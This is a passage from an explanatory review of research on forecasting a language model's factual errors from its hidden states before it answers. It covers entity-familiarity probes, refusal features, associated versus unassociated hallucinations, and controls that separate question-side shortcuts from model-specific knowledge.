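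## How familiar names produce the signal, and which errors it misses

A forecast from the question alone can work because a language model begins to retrieve facts before it begins to answer. Trivia questions usually concern something with a name, such as a town, a film or a footballer. For a prompt like "Barack Obama was born in the city of", retrieval has three stages, which Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarize from earlier research:

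1. In the early layers, the model gathers facts it has stored about Obama into the hidden states of his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, the model picks out the fact that the prompt calls for and makes "Honolulu" a likely next word.

When a name is obscure, the model gathers little information about it in the early layers, so less reaches the end of the prompt. A probe can detect this difference at the name or at the last prompt token. But no stage of this process checks whether the retrieved fact is true, so the errors that probes miss are largely those where the model retrieves a false fact about a familiar name.

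### Scoring a name without a question

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe called KEEN that uses only a name, without a question. The model processes a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon", and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the name. The opening words keep the name out of the first position in the prompt, where hidden states are often unusual in ways that could distort the score.

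KEEN uses three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, which would be layers 23 to 25 of 32. It rescales each number in the hidden state to run from 0 to 1 across the set of names, then averages the three layers into one vector, z. The score is

f(z) = σ(θ · z),

where θ contains one trainable weight for each number in z, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this score and the share of questions about the name that the model answers correctly. Without σ, the scores bunched together around 0.5.

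Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 names from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each, such as "Where was Napoleon born?" They tested the probe, KEEN, on names absent from its training data. The table shows how the model's accuracy on each name correlates with KEEN's score and with the number of views of the name's Wikipedia page.

| Model | KEEN | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.30 |
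| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that KEEN accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between names. Some of the rest is noise in the labels. If a model can answer half of all possible questions about a name, its accuracy on five of them has a standard error of 0.22.

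KEEN also predicted the accuracy of a model's biographies, as measured by FActScore, which splits a biography into separate claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Its predictions correlated with FActScore at 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and 0.77 for Pythia 12B, compared with at most 0.37 for page views. Probes trained only on the short questions still reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.62, so the signal isn't specific to one kind of task.

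The comparison with page views makes fame look like a worse predictor than it is. A few pages get enormous numbers of views, and this kind of correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to the KEEN probe's 0.66. KEEN kept a clearer lead in the other tests.

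One variant of KEEN converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary before fitting the weights. High scores for tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while high scores for numbers, abbreviations and word endings lowered it. This fits the idea that the hidden state contains categories and facts when the name is familiar, but little beyond the spelling when it is not.

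KEEN scores only the name, so a score of 0.55 for Napoleon suggests that the model can answer about half the questions about him, but doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Facts that the model stores but fails to use

KEEN's score for a name tends to rise when the model learns more about it. For each of 20 subjects, Gottesman and Geva separately fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on paragraphs from the subject's Wikipedia article, keeping the original probe. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. The subjects were no more famous than before, so this is better evidence than the correlations are that the probe measures what the model has learned.

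The same experiment showed a type of error that KEEN misses. Fine-tuning on one subject made the model worse at questions about others, but the KEEN scores for those other subjects hardly changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

Gottesman and Geva then copied the hidden states of each name from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between them. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level. The facts were therefore still present at the name, but the later layers had stopped the model from using them. A forecast made from the name alone can't account for a failure later in the computation. The hidden state of the last prompt token is a better basis for the forecast, because it also depends on how well the model transferred the facts from the name.

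### Features for known and unknown names

KEEN's correlations don't show whether the model uses the familiarity signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the signal and observing the model's answers.

To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

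h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ.

Here dⱼ is a direction, or feature, aⱼ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant vector. Training penalizes active features, so only a few are active for any one token. Many features then correspond to a concept people can recognize.

Ferrando and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on the attributes of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between, which makes the two groups easier to separate than the names in ordinary questions.

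For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept the features that worked best across all four types of name. The best "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The behavioural experiments tested the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding a large multiple of the "unknown" feature to the hidden states made the model decline nearly every question. Adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly fewer. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but with the "known" feature added it made up an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

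These changes are drastic, because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. In another test that avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The model therefore seems to rely on this direction when it declines to answer. The autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, so chat training probably connected refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed.

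The features also affect how much information reaches the end of the prompt. Some attention heads copy facts from the name to the last token, and they attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature at a known name reduced this attention, while adding the "known" feature increased it. This helps explain how a probe on the last prompt token can detect familiarity without reading the name directly.

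Ferrando and colleagues also searched the end of the chat template for features that predict errors. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, a single feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. They left out questions that the model declined to answer, so easily predicted "I don't know" replies didn't inflate this score. The feature is also active in ordinary text, in sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

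### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced how those features influenced one another on particular prompts. They then checked the results by changing the same features in the original model.

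When asked to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contains an unfamiliar name, the model wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure with that name. The tracing suggests that the model declines by default in a chat. A group of "can't answer" features is active for chat prompts in general, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

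Increasing the "known" features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism also explains an error the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features enough, the model declined that question too. The model had recognized the name but lacked the answer, so a probe that relies on familiarity would probably have overestimated the chance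 of a correct answer.

This account of the mechanism is incomplete. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question didn't produce a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also chose prompts on which their method worked well, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

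Other models have the familiarity signal but almost never refuse to answer because of it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares famous names with invented ones in several models, including the Polish Bielik family. Even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a linear probe separated the two groups with a score of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist, and the experiments produced only two refusals, both from an 11-billion-parameter model. In such models, a probe could flag questions that the model would answer instead of refusing. It would also flag many real people, because obscure names and invented ones got similar scores.

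### When the model recalls something false

Strong recall doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that the model confidently associates the Eiffel Tower with Dubai when working in Arabic. Adding entity features still steered the model toward this incorrect stored fact.

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama built his political career there, so the two names often appear together in training text, and the model can retrieve "Chicago" much as it would retrieve "Honolulu", the correct answer. If it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it has probably retrieved nothing about her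 and just supplied a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues would call "Chicago" an associated hallucination, because a stored link to the subject produced it, and "Portland" an unassociated one.

They collected 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them at temperature 0. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked attention from later tokens to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

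JS(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average. It is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they labelled the error associated. Otherwise, they labelled it unassociated.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. This share was much higher for the most famous people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated.

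Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting each type of error. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that type. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B and shows whether each method needs the model's answer.

| Method | Reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's last token | Question | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | Question | 0.58 | 0.92 |
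| Probe on the last prompt token | Question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Page views | Question | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | Answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | Answer | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method did far worse on associated errors. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with AUROCs for the last prompt token of 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on the others. The paper gives two different sets of results for Mistral's name probe, but the gap is large in both.

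The best result on associated errors came from a probe that reads only the prompt, so reading the answer as well didn't help here. Probes that read a complete statement can also miss plausible falsehoods. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a widely used test of such probes includes false statements as obvious as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The paper introduces harder tests built from plausible statements and from the model's own answers, and reports that probes still had difficulty generalizing to the model's answers.

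### How a good average can hide the problem

A high overall AUROC can hide a serious weakness on associated errors. For a fixed set of scores, the AUROC over all errors is a weighted average:

A = w · A₁ + (1 − w) · A₂,

where w is the share of errors that are associated, A₁ is the AUROC for associated errors and A₂ is the AUROC for unassociated ones. With the last-prompt-token results for Llama 3 8B and a share of 16%, A is 0.89. Even for the most famous people, with a share of 29%, it would be 0.86. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine two separately trained probes. In Cheang and colleagues' own test on a mixture of errors, training on both types lowered performance on the unassociated ones.

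A test set of mostly obscure names would therefore favour this kind of probe. Real users probably ask about famous people more often, and errors about them are harder to detect.

Cheang and colleagues' definitions of the two error types also exaggerate the gap. They call an error "associated" only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. A detector that measured only this dependence would rank most associated errors above a typical correct answer, so its AUROC for these errors would probably be below 0.5. Many correct answers must also fall below the threshold, but the correct answers are not split into two groups.

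Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling makes similar attention patterns unsurprising, and they offer other evidence. In the middle layers, for example, the hidden states of the names are about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. This measurement isn't fully independent of the labelling, though, because blocking a name probably has more effect when the model represents it more strongly.

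In a fine-tuning experiment that didn't depend on any particular probe, they trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training gave no protection against associated errors. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

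### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models also make mistakes about facts they can usually recall. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct. Llama 3.1 8B met this standard on 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% of Natural Questions.

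They then asked the known questions again with different instructions. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and others resembled ordinary requests to an assistant. Depending on the model and the prompt, 3.7% to 6.4% of the known TriviaQA answers and 7.1% to 13.9% of the known Natural Questions answers became wrong. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B originally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

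The instructions may not be responsible for every change, because the original prompts contained three example questions with answers, while the new ones contained only one. Still, the errors seem genuine. Simhi and colleagues manually checked 40 answers marked as wrong, and only one was essentially correct.

They also tested whether these errors differ from errors caused by ignorance, by shifting the model's hidden states in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, though most errors in both groups remained uncorrected.

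Kim and colleagues' category of "semantic illusions" is broader because it can include facts that a model recalls only occasionally. Simhi and colleagues would not count those facts as known.

Errors on known questions are a small part of the total. With the truthful instructions, Llama 3.1 8B makes them on about 3.5% of all TriviaQA questions, compared with 31% that it never answered correctly. A probe could miss all of them and still have a good overall AUROC. KEEN would be especially likely to miss them, because it gives "Greenland" the same score whatever instruction accompanies the question.

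The model's certainty doesn't reliably reveal these errors either. Certainty was high for 9% to 43% of them, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Different models also tended to make these errors on different questions, even among questions both could answer correctly, so a predictor that sees only the wording would have little information for predicting them.

### What a probe could still detect

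Despite these results, errors on known questions may still be detectable before the model answers. The last prompt token's hidden state reflects the entire prompt, including the instruction that led to "Arctic fox". At temperature 0, that state in the last layer fully determines the first answer token, in this case "Arctic" instead of "Polar". The model has also stored the correct answer, so a probe has something to compare that token with. Only experiments can show whether a simple probe can detect the conflict.

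There is some evidence that this kind of error can be detected in advance. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), which studies the same kind of error, lists early detection among its contributions. Simhi and colleagues also found that a probe trained under one type of instruction worked almost as well under the others, losing less than five percentage points. But their probe read the final token of the answer, so this result doesn't show that errors can be predicted from the question alone.

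On associated errors, the last-prompt-token probe did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69, even though it used only 2,000 training examples and the last layer, which is often not the best one. HalluTracer's AUROCs were somewhat higher on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Many errors on that benchmark are probably associated ones, though nobody has separated the two types there.

A predictor can also estimate the risk of an error without detecting falsehood. If a model knows the birth dates of famous people but often confuses their parents, a probe can learn to give questions about parents a lower score. It would correctly predict more errors on those questions, but it couldn't identify which of two equally familiar people's parents the model had confused.

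The hardest case is a falsehood that the model learned as thoroughly as a fact. If the training text consistently gave the wrong father for a famous person, the model would recall that name just as it recalls a correct one, and a probe might find no conflicting answer in its hidden states. Detecting the error would then require outside evidence, and Cheang and colleagues recommend combining models with fact-checking or document retrieval.

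They also recommend reporting results separately for associated and unassociated errors. Separating the two requires access to the model's attention, but anyone with a test set of named subjects can do a simpler version by comparing the AUROC on subjects with the most and least viewed Wikipedia pages.

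## Checking that the probe reads the model and not only the question

Most language models learn from similar text, so a name that is obscure to one model is usually obscure to others. A probe that gives low scores to obscure names may therefore have learned only which questions are hard for every model, and nothing about the model whose hidden states it reads. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

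Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state as a mixture of two kinds of information:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

The public part contains what any capable model could work out from the question, such as its topic. The private part is specific to one model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. Suppose two models process the question about Hungerford, but only one has learned much about English market towns. The public part is similar in both, so only the private part can show which model will answer correctly. The claim that a model "knows what it knows" is about the private part.

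A predictor that uses only public information can still help a system decide when to look something up. But anyone can build one without access to the hidden states, and it may fail when the questions change.

### Predicting from the wording alone

To measure how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a text-only predictor, also called an assessor. An OpenAI embedding model turned each question into 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression used them to predict whether a particular model would get it right. They trained the predictor on the same trivia questions as the difference-of-averages probe. The table gives the AUROC of the text-only predictor, then of the probe, on trivia and on four kinds of question that neither was trained on.

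| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 → 0.804 | 0.630 → 0.722 | 0.663 → 0.732 | 0.623 → 0.680 | 0.528 → 0.858 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 → 0.826 | 0.583 → 0.708 | 0.672 → 0.880 | 0.568 → 0.770 | 0.449 → 0.835 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 → 0.758 | 0.723 → 0.800 | 0.708 → 0.842 | 0.622 → 0.586 | 0.400 → 0.837 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 → 0.735 | 0.709 → 0.825 | 0.663 → 0.879 | 0.601 → 0.638 | 0.337 → 0.847 |
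| Mistral 7B | 0.846 → 0.796 | 0.673 → 0.760 | 0.710 → 0.880 | 0.638 → 0.645 | 0.493 → 0.782 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 → 0.734 | 0.623 → 0.680 | 0.682 → 0.840 | 0.626 → 0.670 | 0.454 → 0.844 |

On trivia, the probe beats the simpler text-only predictor only for Llama 3.3 70B. A more flexible text-only predictor, built from decision trees, beats the probe for all six models, with AUROCs of up to 0.898. So the wording of a trivia question is at least as useful for predicting wrong answers as the information this probe extracts from the hidden states.

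On the new datasets, the probe outperforms the text-only predictor in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its average lead is 0.09 on birth years, 0.16 on cities and 0.05 on medals. On arithmetic, the text-only predictor mostly scores below 0.5, so it tends to rank the questions backwards.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe is the strongest method on all four new datasets, but their results contain two exceptions. For Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, the text-only predictor scored 0.622 against the probe's 0.586. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, asking the model for its confidence as a percentage scored 0.913 against the probe's 0.835. They also report that the probe leads the best alternative on birth years by 10 to 22 points, while their table implies 6 to 12.

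### Does better transfer prove self-knowledge?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's competence that the question's wording lacks. But the two predictors also differ in ways other than their access to the model.

One difference is that the probe only computes two averages, while the text-only predictor adjusts thousands of weights to fit the trivia questions, which gives it more chances to learn patterns peculiar to trivia. The decision trees, which are more flexible still, beat logistic regression on trivia for all six models but did worse on birth years, cities and medals for all six. A fairer test would compute the difference of averages on the embeddings too, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report.

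The probe may also outperform a text-embedding baseline because its input represents the question better. An embedding model learns to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so it may only weakly represent how famous a name is or how large a number is. The language model's hidden states probably represent both much better, but so would any other language model's. Testing this explanation requires comparing the probe with one trained on a second language model's hidden states.

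### Shortcuts in the datasets

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used sBERT, a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters. It is too small to store many facts, so they treat its score at predicting errors as an estimate of how predictable they are from the question alone. On six datasets, a classifier using its embeddings predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83.

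They identify three shortcuts that make this possible:

- A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic alone predicts many errors.
- Two-option questions are easier to guess than open ones, so the format predicts success too.
- If an incomplete answer list gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader rejects "mathematics", and a predictor can learn that questions of this form often count as errors.

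Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use by testing on topics absent from training. On Mintaka, they also removed the two-option questions. The table shows the AUROC before and after these changes. The probe is a small neural network trained on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Sentence embeddings | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short factual prompts) | 0.826 → 0.576 | 0.888 → 0.703 |
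| Mintaka (varied factual questions) | 0.667 → 0.616 | 0.771 → 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 → 0.619 | 0.847 → 0.686 |

Seo and colleagues subtract the first score from the second and treat the difference as a measure of self-awareness. The difference rose from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel, hardly changed on Mintaka and fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. They suggest that probes use more private information when fewer shortcuts are available.

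The subtraction can produce such a change by itself, because AUROCs aren't additive. Suppose a public and a private signal are independent and normally distributed, and each separates right from wrong answers by one standard deviation. Each has an AUROC of 0.76 alone, and the best combination reaches 0.84, so subtracting the public signal's AUROC leaves only 0.08 for the private signal. If the public signal disappears, its AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance, and the remainder roughly triples to 0.26 although the private signal is unchanged.

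The remainder can also be too large, because sBERT probably misses some public information, such as which names are famous, and whatever it misses is counted as self-awareness.

Seo and colleagues also tested a single-number score, which can carry little information about the topic. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first answer token. On new topics, this method reached 0.731 on ParaRel and 0.755 on Mintaka, slightly above the probe on both. The score can still reflect general difficulty, since an obscure question may lower these probabilities in every model.

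### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

Some mathematics problems have difficulty ratings based on student performance, so researchers can compare human difficulty with a model's own success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict both from the same hidden states, using about 4,000 problems from a school competition. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the student ratings and 0.64 with the model's success rate. A predictor based on word counts reached 0.72 and 0.47.

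A probe can thus predict a question's difficulty for humans more accurately than the model's own chance of success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with a correlation of 0.88 for ratings based on students and 0.58 for ratings based on language models' attempts. But the two sets of ratings cover different problems, which may explain part of the gap.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail by majority vote better than the student ratings did, at every level of reasoning effort. Their probes were therefore not just estimating how hard the problems are for humans. The result doesn't show whether the probe detected weaknesses specific to GPT-OSS-20B or those of language models in general.

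### Reading a different model's hidden states

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of the model swap in 2022. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, and trained each to predict P(IK). On TriviaQA, 650 test questions were answered correctly only by model A, and 826 only by model B. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions only it answered correctly than on those only the other model did. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, this difference should not appear in both models.

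They also trained each model to predict the other's results. For B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's results, both starting points gave 0.863. So the matching model helped in one case out of two, and its average advantage was only 0.013.

Ji and colleagues used Mistral 7B's hidden states to predict the errors of Llama-2-7B. They report F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

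| Task | Llama 2's own states | Mistral's states |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74.33 | 72.39 |
| Question answering | 82.37 | 80.46 |
| Summarization | 88.08 | 83.63 |
| Translation | 76.90 | 73.10 |

Mistral's states predicted Llama 2's errors nearly as well as Llama 2's own states did, although they contain no direct information about what happens inside Llama 2. Most of the predictor's success on these tasks must therefore come from information that both models share. Ji and colleagues stress that a model's own states work best, but they didn't run the reverse test, predicting Mistral's errors from Llama 2's states. The small gap might only mean that Llama 2's states suit the classifier better.

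Other studies have found no consistent advantage for a model's own states. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had language models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, predict their own and other models' correctness, and found that they were not systematically better at predicting their own. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's accuracy under different image conditions. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the probe on its own states reached a partial correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for probes on two other models' states. These probes had few conditions to learn from, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

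### Questions on which models disagree

If two models agree on 80% of questions, a signal that one will succeed is also good evidence that the other will too. This can hide private information in both. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained probes on all the questions but also tested them separately on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

The table gives the AUROC of a probe on the model's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The first figure covers all test questions, and the second covers only the disagreements.

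| Model whose errors the probe predicts | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 → +0.023 | +0.018 → +0.034 | +0.021 → +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 → +0.032 | 0.000 → +0.018 | −0.012 → +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 → +0.016 | −0.010 → +0.015 | −0.007 → +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → +0.022 | −0.006 → +0.015 |

Across all questions, only Gemma's own states predict its errors better than other models' states do. Gemma's states are also unusually good at predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better. On questions where the models disagree, nearly every model's own states predict its errors better. This advantage is close to zero in the early layers and grows with depth, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts about a name as it processes the prompt. The advantage doesn't appear on mathematics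 questions.

This is the best evidence so far that question-only probes read some private information about factual recall, but not much. Ashuach and colleagues describe a gap of about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not 5 points of AUROC. Their figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.50 on the TriviaQA disagreements for the probe on Llama's own states, and about 0.49 for the best alternative. The probes on the three smaller models' own states reach about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. A probe that ranks trivia questions well overall is therefore close to guessing at which of two similar models will be right.

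Testing on disagreements also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma's states indicate that it has retrieved an answer. On ordinary questions, this makes Llama more likely to be right too. Among the disagreements, Llama is wrong on every question that Gemma answers correctly, so the same sign makes Llama more likely to be wrong. The gap on these questions is evidence that private information exists, but it overstates how much a model's own states would help on ordinary questions.

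Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from names and topics. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the hidden states for this shortened text. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' advantage over chance, and on Mintaka about half. The shortened text doesn't specify which fact is needed to answer the question, so familiarity with the subject accounts for much of the signal.

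### Moving a probe to another task

A probe that reads a model's general sense of whether it can do a task should work across tasks. Ji and colleagues trained a probe on translation and tested it on question answering, where its forecasts were right 37.5% of the time. A probe trained on question answering and tested on translation was right 65.1% of the time. Probes trained on the same task they were tested on did much better.

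The F1 scores, 20.45 and 51.34, help to explain these results. Suppose a probe gives every question the same label, and a share p of the questions really has that label. Its accuracy is p. Its F1, averaged over the two labels in proportion to their frequency, is

2p²/(1 + p).

The formula gives 0.2045 for p = 0.375 and 0.5134 for p = 0.651. Both match Ji and colleagues' figures exactly, so each probe almost certainly gave every question from the other task the same label. The formula also fits number conversion, where accuracy was 96.00% and F1 was 94.04, so the probe for that task probably gave a single label too.

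Ji and colleagues show that the threshold failed to transfer, but they don't report an AUROC, so the ranking is untested. The ranking may have transferred better than the threshold, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the same problem geometrically. They learned a separate direction from each dataset and compared them by cosine similarity,

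cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular. Cities and birth years were an exception, and these two were also closer to the trivia direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some directions capture features of the dataset that go along with correctness. If a model knows European cities best, for instance, the difference between its averages will partly point towards "European", which is no use for predicting Olympic medals.

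Two nearly perpendicular directions can still share a useful signal. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, with the specific parts perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The dot product is then 1 and each squared length is 10, so the cosine is 0.1. The common part could still help on both datasets.

An experiment on refusals also suggests that a large angle between two directions doesn't necessarily mean they have different effects. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used three methods to find a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that controls whether it declines a question. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing the hidden state along any of them turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

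Cross-task transfer is therefore better at showing how general a signal is than whether it is private to the model. How famous a name is, for example, is public information that can help predict errors on many datasets. A model could also have separate private signals for recalling facts and for translating, and these might not transfer between the two tasks.

### Controls for a new probe

Kazei also compared probes with four text-based predictors, including one that used word counts and one that used the topic and an expected difficulty category. The main test set, ConfabQA, includes obscure questions about events before the models' training ended. Without these questions, a probe could do well by learning that questions about recent years usually lead to errors.

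For Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based predictor at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, a difference within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA and TriviaQA, the lead was 21 to 25 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, which might have strengthened the signal. But the text-based predictors learned from at most 800 questions per dataset, too few to learn much about rare names, so some of Llama's lead could still come from information available without access to the model.

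In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write conclusions to logical arguments. When predictions were made before the model answered, a predictor using four difficulty features, such as the number of premises and the prompt's length, transferred better than every hidden-state probe.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, removed difficulty completely by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same logic question. After 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A question-only probe can't take this test, because it gives both answers the same score. It needs controls that compare different questions:

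- Length and format: fit a predictor on prompt length and question type alone. Another option is to subtract from each number in the hidden state the part that length predicts, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does for programming tasks.
- Topic: test on topics that were absent from training, and compute the AUROC within each topic as well as overall.
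- Popularity: use the logarithm of page views, since raw counts made fame look like a much weaker rival to KEEN than it was.
- Wording: train a text-only predictor on embeddings from a strong model, with the same labelled questions and the same type of classifier as the probe.
- Another model's states: train the same probe on a second language model, preferably a stronger one. Report the difference on all questions and on those where the models disagree, then repeat the test with the models' roles exchanged.

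If there is time for only one control, the best choice is to train the probe on another model's states. A second language model also represents the question's length, topic and wording, and probably the fame of its subject, so this comparison covers much of what the other four controls test separately. It takes one extra pass over each prompt and needs new labels only to find the questions on which the models disagree.

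## Mathematics, code and questions that need reasoning

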